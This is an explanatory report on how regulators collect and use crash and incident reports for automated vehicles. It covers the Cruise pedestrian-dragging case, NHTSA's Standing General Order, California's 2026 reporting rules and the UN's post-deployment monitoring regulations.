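Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them later described seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. But the car was already pulling over, because its design did not require it to wait for them. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

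### A rare combination with a simple remedy

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, kept the fleet on the road after the crash, which he called an "edge case". Some employees thought it was unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in their discussions.

Under Koopman's definition the crash was an edge case, since Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software that could have contributed to it. People cross against the signal, drivers fail to yield, and a person who has just been hit may end up under a car. These events are familiar individually, but the software could not handle them when they happened within a few seconds of each other, with the sensors partly blocked and the map wrong.

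Vogt also called the event extremely rare, but Cruise's cars had driven too few miles to establish how rare it was. They had driven just over five million miles, and this was the first crash in which one had injured a pedestrian. One such injury in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about once in 900,000 miles to once in 200 million.

Cruise could have prevented the dragging without foreseeing this exact chain of events. Koopman recommends that a car that has hit something it can't identify stay where it is until a remote assistant has looked at the scene. The same rule would protect a fallen cyclist or a child who had run into the road. It would also leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking San Francisco's streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design that cleared the road too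 quickly.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise was slow to put together what its own people and computers had recorded. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and could tell that the car had moved after the first impact, but the company rated the crash as a minor collision for the first two hours. The full video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received an alert about it until 6:28. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had dragged the woman, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

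More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the internet connection was poor, and the employee showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video about two and a half hours later.

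California's DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees recalled playing the full video for the DMV, but a forensic review could not establish which version they showed. City police, fire and transport officials saw the full video, and Cruise discussed the dragging with them.

The written reports to NHTSA are easier to judge, because the form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report, and two more senior employees approved it. One of them, a deputy general counsel, had discussed the dragging in a meeting that morning. In the second report, about a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. After General Motors urged it to give a fuller account, Cruise finally disclosed in the third report, in early November, that the car had pulled the woman forward.

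One of Cruise's lawyers drafted an explanation for employees, which the company did not use, saying that the purpose of the reports was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. A regulator that received only such notifications could count crashes but learn little from them. The Nissan's driver had caused the first collision, but the dragging pointed to a defect in Cruise's software, and other cars running that software could have done the same thing.

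NHTSA had sources other than Cruise's reports. On 13 October, it raised with Cruise the car's movement after the collision. Three days later, it opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media.

### Penalties and recall

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

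Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay penalties of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the CPUC. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

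The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. NHTSA's current maximum for a related series of reporting violations is about $139 million. Cruise lost far more through the suspension and the collapse of trust that followed its incomplete account of the crash. Koopman thinks this mishandling, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

### The federal order as it now stands

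Cruise broke an earlier version of the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Before then, the agency learned about crashes of automated cars haphazardly, from news stories, the police or companies that volunteered the information. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

The order applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 it named 106, including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Owners of private cars do not have to report crashes under it.

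A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. The 30-second margin allows for the time it takes to pass control between the system and a person, and for confusion about which of them was driving. It also means that the company must report the crash even if the system switched off just before the impact.

The deadline depends on the outcome of the crash.

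| Deadline | Crashes involving an ADS |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company has notice | Someone dies or goes to hospital; a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deploys; or a vehicle needs towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage |
| 15th of the following month | Crashes with less damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

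Crashes of driver-assistance systems need a report only if they meet the five-day criteria, and a tow alone is not enough.

Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to file a first report within one day, send updates on fixed dates when nothing has changed, or submit a monthly form when they have had no crashes. When several companies are involved in one crash, usually only one has to report it. NHTSA also shortened the form and stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated car.

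The longer deadline would probably have made little difference in Cruise's case, because Cruise knew about the dragging within seven hours and still left it out of its second report. But the old rules required an update at a fixed time, which gave the company another chance to correct the record. Under the present rules, a company has to send an update only when it receives materially new information about the crash, and it has until the middle of the following month to send it.

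Dropping minor collisions from the reporting requirement carries a larger risk. NHTSA found that such reports seldom led to follow-up, and many involved a stationary car that someone else hit. But an automated car that brakes for no reason can cause the driver behind to hit it. If the damage is slight, nobody has to report the crash, and a pattern of needless braking may stay hidden until it causes a more serious crash. NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash and relies on reports of more severe crashes to detect the problem.

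### How many reports the order produces

In May 2026 NHTSA expected about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, with companies reporting 2,810 of them within five days and 2,615 in monthly reports. This forecast is part of a paperwork estimate that federal law requires, and it looks high compared with the number of crashes companies have reported.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports 517 alleged ADS crashes from 16 June to the end of 2025. That rate would produce about 950 crashes a year, less than a fifth of the forecast. Fleets are growing quickly, which may explain part of the gap, but NHTSA has not reconciled the two figures. Neither figure accounts for how far automated cars drove, so neither shows whether they are becoming safer.

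NHTSA says that its contact with companies reporting under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These totals appear to cover driver-assistance systems as well as ADSs.

### Early warning without mileage or near misses

NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism". Its staff read individual reports, look for signs of a defect and ask the company for more information when they find any. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order because it did not design the order to produce safety scorecards, but it can demand mileage during an investigation.

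This is reasonable for a defect investigator, since the dragging in San Francisco was alarming regardless of how many miles Cruise had driven. But a regulator also needs to notice failures that are worrying only because they happen too often. Ten low-speed collisions with parked cars might be a good record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 500,000. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars or records data better.

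NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses. It had received 14 comments on its plan to renew the order, and some commenters asked for more reporting. The agency answered that requiring reports of near misses, or of successful automated interventions without an impact, would increase the burden on industry.

Good arguments support NHTSA's focus on crashes rather than near misses. An impact is a fairly objective event, whereas companies would need a definition of a near miss. A definition that included every instance of hard braking would capture many cases in which the car did the right thing. A company with better sensors would detect more near misses and might appear more dangerous than a careless competitor. Useful reports could also be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

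The cost to companies is a weaker argument, at least on NHTSA's figures. The agency estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time and costs about $253, and that the whole order costs industry about $2.4 million a year. If there were ten reportable near misses for each of the 5,425 expected crashes, the additional reports would cost companies about $13.7 million a year, or roughly $200,000 for each of the 67 companies NHTSA expects to report ADS crashes. The increase would be substantial but would hardly ruin companies running large fleets. NHTSA would have the harder problem, because its staff would have to deal with about 150 extra reports a day.

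The public seems to favour broader reporting. In a national survey from January 2026, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions or other incidents that jeopardise safety, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Because the question combined collisions with other incidents, the result does not show how many people would support requiring companies to report near misses alone.

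### Dangerous events that are not crashes

The order counts only physical impacts as crashes. If a robotaxi hits nothing, the company does not have to report that it passed a stopped school bus while children were boarding, or that it entered a closed freeway and drove past workers.

The definition can require a report on a minor event but not on a much more dangerous one that reveals more about the software. A company has to file a monthly report if its robotaxi clips a traffic cone and damages it, even though the damage is only a few dollars, because no other vehicle was involved. The company has nothing to file if the car drives between the cones and through the construction zone at speed without hitting anything.

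Regulators learn of problems later if they count only crashes. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. If one in 500 such entries ended in a collision, there would be about a 95% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. NHTSA could then read every crash report without learning of the problem.

NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints and news reports, and manufacturers must report a safety defect even if no one has been hurt. Waymo's failures with school buses and closed freeways both ended in recalls despite the gap in the order. But a failure at night on an empty road is much less likely to have a witness.

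A narrower reporting duty would avoid most of the burden. NHTSA could list a few serious events that companies must report even without contact, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed road or driving the wrong way. The 24 violations that Austin's school district had counted by January 2026 and the 24 freeway entries would have required 48 reports. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours each, they would have taken 96 hours and cost about $12,000.

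Such a list would cover only hazards that somebody has already thought of, and a company can report only the events it detects. The list would still help a regulator check repairs by showing whether a known failure had continued after a recall.

### Gaps in the reports themselves

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. It has a good case, especially for the written account, where Cruise should have described the dragging. Outsiders also need the software version to tell whether a failure continued after an update.

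Consumer Reports' other complaint is that a company has to report only the crashes it learns of. The group cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month, although it was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. Such a requirement matters less for robotaxis, because their operators watch them closely, but it will matter more if people start to buy cars with an ADS.

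Nobody independently verifies the reports before NHTSA publishes them. The agency argues that verification would delay the reports, and that it can compare them with police records, complaints and news coverage. NHTSA found out about the dragging within days, even though Cruise had left it out of two reports. But that crash injured someone in the centre of a large city, and police and firefighters were at the scene.

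### The planned permanent rule

NHTSA plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley expects the proposal to follow the current order closely but says it may widen what companies must report. The regulation would therefore be the natural place to add requirements to report mileage or dangerous events that do not end in a crash.

NHTSA is behind schedule on its crash reporting rule. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* described a plan to publish the proposal in November. When the article was written, the order was still due to expire in April 2026, so the target was November 2025 at the latest. NHTSA was still drafting the proposal at the end of July 2026. Over the same months, the agency published several proposals to adapt existing standards, such as those for windscreen wipers and brakes, to cars without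 manual controls.

### California's rules since April 2026

California's reporting rules go further than the federal government's. Its new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must send to the state under each type of permit. A company first gets a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, then one to test without a safety driver, and finally a deployment permit for regular public service.

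| Report to the DMV | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Stalled vehicles | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, but only for systems that need a person ready to take over |
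| Police notices of noncompliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The change in the first row closes a gap that the Cruise crash exposed. In 2023 Cruise concluded that it did not have to send the DMV a written collision report, because its car was operating under a deployment permit and it understood the requirement to cover only cars with testing permits. Companies must now report collisions under every permit, on terms that follow the federal order.

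Mileage is the most useful addition for anyone who wants to compare companies. The DMV can use it with the collision reports to calculate each company's crash rate in the state. Mileage could also help in interpreting the other reports, for example by showing whether vehicles are stalling more often per mile or the fleet is just driving more.

Reports of stalled vehicles cover a type of failure that the federal order misses. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions without hitting anything. Under the new rules, a company has to report vehicles immobilised in such an event. However, companies report these figures only once a quarter for deployed fleets, so the DMV may receive them up to three months after the event. The DMV can still use them to study trends, but that delay is too long for responding to an emergency.

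Companies report much less of the other two kinds of data after deployment. Braking events are the closest the rules come to covering near misses, and companies stop reporting them once a car moves to a deployment permit. A fleet drives the most miles at this stage and is most likely to encounter rare situations. Reports from testing don't help with failures that arrive in a later software release, as Waymo's school bus defect did, although a regulator might reasonably expect the worst braking problems to appear during testing.

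The system failure category covers malfunctions, and deployed robotaxis are exempt from reporting them because nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Even without the exemption, the category would probably miss most of the failures that matter here. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian and Waymo's cars passed school buses even though all their equipment was working.

### Police notices of noncompliance

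California's most direct response to dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash is the police notice. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car appear to break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority. The rule covers both deployed cars and cars being tested.

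A notice could cover an illegal pass of a school bus, a drive into a closed lane, or an event like the Waymo car's encounter with the highway patrol on Interstate 280. It gives the DMV an account from someone outside the company within three days, which neither the federal order nor the quarterly reports can do.

But California's memo describes notices only for violations that an officer observes, so cameras like Austin's may not help. If police see one in every 200 violations of a certain kind, and a software fault causes 50 of them in a year, the chance that the DMV receives even one notice is only about 22%. The rule also doesn't require a company to report violations that it finds in its own recordings.

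NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws and encourages states to align their reporting with its own. Companies would benefit from filing one set of reports instead of several. But if federal reporting still covered only crashes, aligning the rules could mean losing the data on mileage, stalls and police notices that California has just begun to collect.

The first monthly reports under the new rules were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly ones on 30 September. In its memo, the DMV does not commit to publishing them, and no figures from them seem to be public yet. DMV staff can use the reports to compare companies by crashes per mile, but until the DMV releases figures, researchers and passengers depend on whatever mileage each company chooses to disclose.

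## The UN rules on monitoring after release

California's reports on stalled cars and police notices cover dangerous events without a crash, but only in that state. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva approved rules that could introduce broader requirements in most large car markets. Manufacturers would have to monitor their self-driving vehicles throughout their time in service, report serious events to an authority, and use the findings to correct their systems.

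The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which have matching technical requirements. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. Both texts apply to any automated driving system, including one that may ask a person in the car to take over.

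### Why there are two texts

Governments check new vehicles in two ways. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in if it finds a problem. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the forum works under two treaties because no single treaty suits both systems.

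| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Members include | United States, China, Canada, EU, Japan | EU, Japan, South Korea |
| Legal force | None until a country writes it into its own law | Binding on the countries that apply it |
| Approval in one country | No automatic recognition elsewhere | Other countries that apply it recognise the approval |
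| Status in early December 2026 | Established on 24 June 2026 | Draft, with the period for objections still open |

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China, the EU and Russia, voted for the global regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not change any country's law, but each member should now start the process of adding all or part of the text to its own rules. A member that decides it cannot do so only has to send the forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

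China's representative said in January 2026 that a national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on ADSs. It has proposed chapters on work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

News reports disagreed about when the new rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) said January 2027. For Regulation 185, the legal notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. In early December, almost two months of that period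 remained. Even if the regulation enters into force, it will not apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, called the rules "the world's first global framework to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles". That may become true of Regulation 185, but the global regulation does not give any car permission to drive anywhere.

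### What a manufacturer has to watch and report

The rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March 2026 that they rely more on a company's safety management system, safety case and monitoring than on such tests. This approach suits rare situations, since no list of tests could include them all. But an error in a safety case can go unnoticed for years if the monitoring is poor.

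In the safety case, the manufacturer must show that its ADS drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody has yet turned that standard into numbers for every situation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one method, in which expert assessors record their opinion of how well a human is driving. This method would have to expand greatly to cover the range of situations and driving cultures in Europe alone.

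The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for handling safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. It must include regular independent audits by people inside and outside the company, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences once the vehicles are on the road. In the January 2026 draft, the thresholds for these classes included an injury that needed medical attention and vehicle damage that required a tow.

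The monitoring also extends to events without injury or damage. The drafters have been preparing examples of an ADS operating outside its ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Status of GID for post-deployment provisions*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* shows that they have also discussed which maintenance problems a company should report, such as a repairer failing to follow the manufacturer's instructions. NHTSA's order, by contrast, counts only physical impacts.

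The guidance provides separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. A short-term report can alert an authority to a single serious event, while a periodic report covers the fleet's record over a longer time, so it can reveal a pattern in events that seem minor individually.

Each vehicle also needs a data storage system, which records safety-relevant information about the ADS. *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, May 2026) gives the recording interval for camera images as seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, such a recording would have shown most of the dragging that the company left out of its reports.

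### From a report to a correction

The rules make monitoring part of the safety management system because a report makes the fleet safer only if somebody acts on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Change to the explanation on reportable occurrences* (2026) summarises guidance that links event monitoring to event analysis, system updates and continuous improvement.

One way to make this link work is to attach a safety performance indicator to each claim in the safety case, as *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) recommends. The indicator is a quantity the company can measure on the road to check whether the assumptions behind the claim hold.

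Suppose a safety case claims that the cars wrongly enter at most one in every 1,000 closed lanes they meet. The indicator would be the number of entries divided by the number of closures. If the cars met 500 closures and entered three of them, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a fleet with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have only about a 1.4% chance of entering three or more. Confirming the claim would take about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. Monitoring can therefore refute an optimistic claim much sooner than it can confirm a sound one, provided that the company counts the closures as well as the failures.

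*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes field monitoring for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over. It gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet. In such a manoeuvre, a car that cannot continue safely tries to reach a safer state, often by stopping.

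Studying these manoeuvres is a good way to find situations that the car classified as too difficult. It misses mistakes that the car makes with high confidence, as do the common triggers for saving fleet data.

### A car stopped in a closed lane

An invented event shows where the procedure is strong and where it is unclear. In a country that applies Regulation 185, a robotaxi drives between cones into a closed freeway lane at night. It detects road workers ahead, stops, and stays in the lane for six minutes. A works lorry has to brake hard to avoid it. The car touches nothing, and nobody is hurt.

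The manufacturer first has to learn that something went wrong. If the ADS detected that it could not continue, its log will record a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for the safer state the system tries to reach. If the ADS instead treated the workers as an ordinary obstacle, the log may record only a long wait. A remote assistant or the road crew might then be the first to notice the mistake.

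Engineers next look at the recorded data, which will include images from the seven seconds before the stop if the stop triggers a recording. Even at a steady 65 miles an hour, a car covers only about 200 metres in that time, so the images would not include a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) back. The engineers would need the company's own longer recordings to find out whether the car had missed the sign or detected it and driven on.

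The company then has to classify the event. Nobody needs medical attention or a tow, so the event meets neither of those thresholds in the January draft. It may still be reportable if construction zones lie outside the car's ODD. If a competitor's ODD includes construction zones, its car could make the same stop without leaving the ODD, and the competitor would have to decide whether the stop was "significant" for some other reason. A British paper from October 2026 lists reporting after a fallback among the questions the drafters still have to settle.

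A short-term report lets the authority ask about the event while its cause is still present in the fleet. If the event appears only in a periodic report, other cars may repeat the mistake before the authority learns of the first one.

Whatever the class, the safety management system should lead the company to investigate. Engineers would search the fleet's recordings for similar entries and compare the number with the claim in the safety case. They might keep the cars off freeways at night until the software was repaired, then check the repair at different kinds of closures. The company would also have to revise the safety case, because its argument about closed lanes would no longer match the evidence.

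### The EU's earlier rules

The EU already imposed a similar duty on manufacturers. Under Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, they must report specified data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. The regulation's recitals (EUR-Lex) describe this reporting as part of the approval system, alongside safety management and checks on simulation. The UN rules are largely similar but also cover systems that need a person ready to take over. The European Commission (2026) amended the EU regulation in March to add specifications for automated parking.

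European practice lags behind the law. In April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a system for this assessment. Approval authorities may therefore receive the first reports under Regulation 185 before they have much experience using such reports to find failures.

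### Can near misses warn of crashes?

Crashes are lagging indicators, because they are recorded only after the harm has happened. A leading indicator measures something that should come before a crash, such as near misses or following too closely. If it does predict crashes, a regulator could spot a dangerous fleet sooner, since near misses are more frequent than crashes.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises research on such indicators that the European Commission presented to the UN drafting group in October 2026. The researchers used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars, which contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Counting both, rather than crashes alone, would give 6,664 events and cut the chance error in a rate by more than half. The larger count is useful only if a change in near-crashes reliably goes with a change in crashes.

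The summary gives results for two indicators. Distance headway is the distance to the vehicle in front. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds. No collision is predicted if the gap is not closing, even if it is small.

The researchers measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of crashes that a warning threshold catches against the share of normal driving that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

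AUC = probability that a random crash looks more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. This means distance headway correctly picked out the crash in about 88 of every 100 random pairs.

These scores are good for such simple measurements, but they don't show that the indicators predict crashes. A car about to hit the one in front is almost by definition close to it, so an indicator can detect a crash as it develops without predicting which fleet will have more crashes next year.

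The AUC also does not account for how rare crashes are. If the values for crashes and normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.883 allows a threshold that catches about 80% of crashes and flags about 20% of normal driving. If one clip in 100,000 contains a crash, a million clips would contain ten crashes. The threshold would flag eight of them, along with about 200,000 clips of normal driving, which is more than a company could have people review.

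Human drivers also differ from an ADS. A short gap is dangerous for a person who may be looking at a phone, but an ADS that reacts faster might manage the same gap safely. An ADS might also keep long gaps and still fail in ways that can't be detected by measuring gaps. For example, Waymo's cars could pass a stopped school bus or enter an empty closed lane with plenty of space in front of them.

To show that an indicator predicts crashes, researchers would have to measure it in many automated fleets or software versions and check whether those with worse values later had more crashes per mile. The Commission's researchers plan to extend their work to more data sets and to collect data in the field. In the meantime, the indicators can still help a company compare two software releases on the same roads. If cars follow others closely twice as often after an update, engineers have good reason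 to investigate, even if they can't say how many crashes the change would cause.

### Vague thresholds

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and self-driving developers in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected to much of the January draft. It argued that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. The draft also used the presence of an ambulance as a sign of injury, but the Alliance doubted that a car could reliably detect one. A minor bump might damage a sensor and leave a modern car needing a tow, so the tow-away threshold could also fill the reports with trivial events.

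The point about injuries is good, mainly because vague terms make comparisons between companies unreliable. If one company counts injuries that need only a bandage and another counts only hospital visits, the company that reports more carefully will look more dangerous. The Alliance proposes copying the thresholds in NHTSA's order, which refer to hospital treatment. But that order also has a tow-away criterion for ADS crashes, so copying it would keep one of the thresholds the Alliance objects to.

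The Alliance also complained that the safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without any guidance on how many are enough, and warned that this would create an infinite space to test. The difficulty is real, but it comes more from the variety of situations on the road than from the wording of the rule. If the tail is heavy, no fixed number of situations would be enough, and a company that reached the number might stop looking for more. A regulator could instead ask for an estimate of the missing mass and track whether it falls.

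The drafters have responded mainly with a guidance document, which the UN working party submitted to the world forum in November 2026. It includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This should help authorities apply the rules consistently. However, the document cannot add obligations, so a company could still dispute a threshold that appears only there.

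### The company's own account

Regulators will depend heavily on what manufacturers choose to record and how they classify it. A company may leave out an important fact, as Cruise did, and an ADS may not flag its own mistakes.

The UN rules offer some protection against both problems. Auditors can check whether a company looks for failures and follows them up, and investigators can compare the written account with records from the data storage system. But an audit of procedures may not reveal that a particular report is incomplete. Catching failures that the company missed or left out would still require outside sources such as police notices, complaints and the cameras on Austin's school buses.

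The Alliance, speaking for manufacturers, points out that American courts can order companies to hand over documents, and it wants protection against internal safety analyses being used as admissions in lawsuits. A company that expects its frank analyses to be used in court has a reason to write less. Protection for the analyses would be easier to defend if the basic facts of each event, including the software version, were public.

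### Who will assess the reports?

The Alliance argues that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. It also fears that NHTSA would need new legal powers and staff to conduct a review before release. It would prefer the agency to audit documents and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after release.

This would reduce the work before release, but it would make good monitoring more important, because a regulator that has not examined a safety case in detail needs to find out quickly when the case is wrong. The Alliance asks that manufacturers not have to report similar information twice and that the UN thresholds match NHTSA's. Avoiding duplicate forms is sensible, but if the common form covered only crashes, the regulator would lose the warnings that the Alliance's own plan depends on.

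Mutual recognition under Regulation 185 could save work, because one country's authority can rely on another's approval. But a weak assessment in one country can also let cars with the same flaw onto roads in many others, so the authorities would need to share what they learn from cars in service.

### The October 2026 proposals

The drafting group began revising the rules before Regulation 185 took effect. Its co-chairs come from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and some of the most detailed criticism has come from those governments. The British list of faults includes a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", reporting templates that classify damage differently from one another, and measurements without units.

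The European Commission conceded part of the carmakers' objection by proposing objective, measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence. For collisions, it wants thresholds for every category of vehicle based on delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. Such a threshold would be easier to apply consistently than "medical attention". But an event without an impact has no delta-V, so closed lanes and school buses would need separate criteria.

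Other parts of the Commission's proposal correspond closely to failures in the United States:

| Proposal | Failure that it might help with |
|---|---|
| Recovery plan for failures across a fleet | Waymo's cars waiting at dark signals during the San Francisco power cut |
| Clear division of duties between manufacturer and operator | A mistake that a taxi operator notices before the manufacturer does |
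| Leading safety performance indicators | Dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash |
| Explicit steps from findings to correction and review of the approval | School bus violations that continued after Waymo's first fix |

The last of these could matter most, because under Regulation 185 an authority approves a system based on a safety case. If monitoring undermines that case, the authority needs a definite point at which to reconsider the approval, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

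The United Kingdom also asked what an ADS should do when expected remote support does not arrive. Japan asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. It warned that investigators may find it hard to trace the cause of an accident involving one of these systems. A company could then report every failure promptly but still be unable to explain it or show that a repair had worked.

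In September the working party set up a task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The drafters are also preparing guidance on turning events found through monitoring into test scenarios. If one company's car fails in a rare situation, such as an unusual road closure, other companies could then test their cars on it before their cars meet it on the road.

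Sharing new types of situation between companies would reduce the missing mass but not eliminate it. If ten fleets of equal size met the same types of situation, with a power-law tail of b = 1.25, sharing every new type would give each company the benefit of ten times the driving and cut the missing mass by about 37%. In practice, the benefit would depend on whether companies described events in enough detail for others to reproduce them, which commercial secrecy could prevent. The Commission has therefore proposed confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data.

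The group expects at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the deadline for the final ones. Regulation 185 could have been in force for two years by then, with authorities using the present definitions to judge fleets that keep growing and changing their software.
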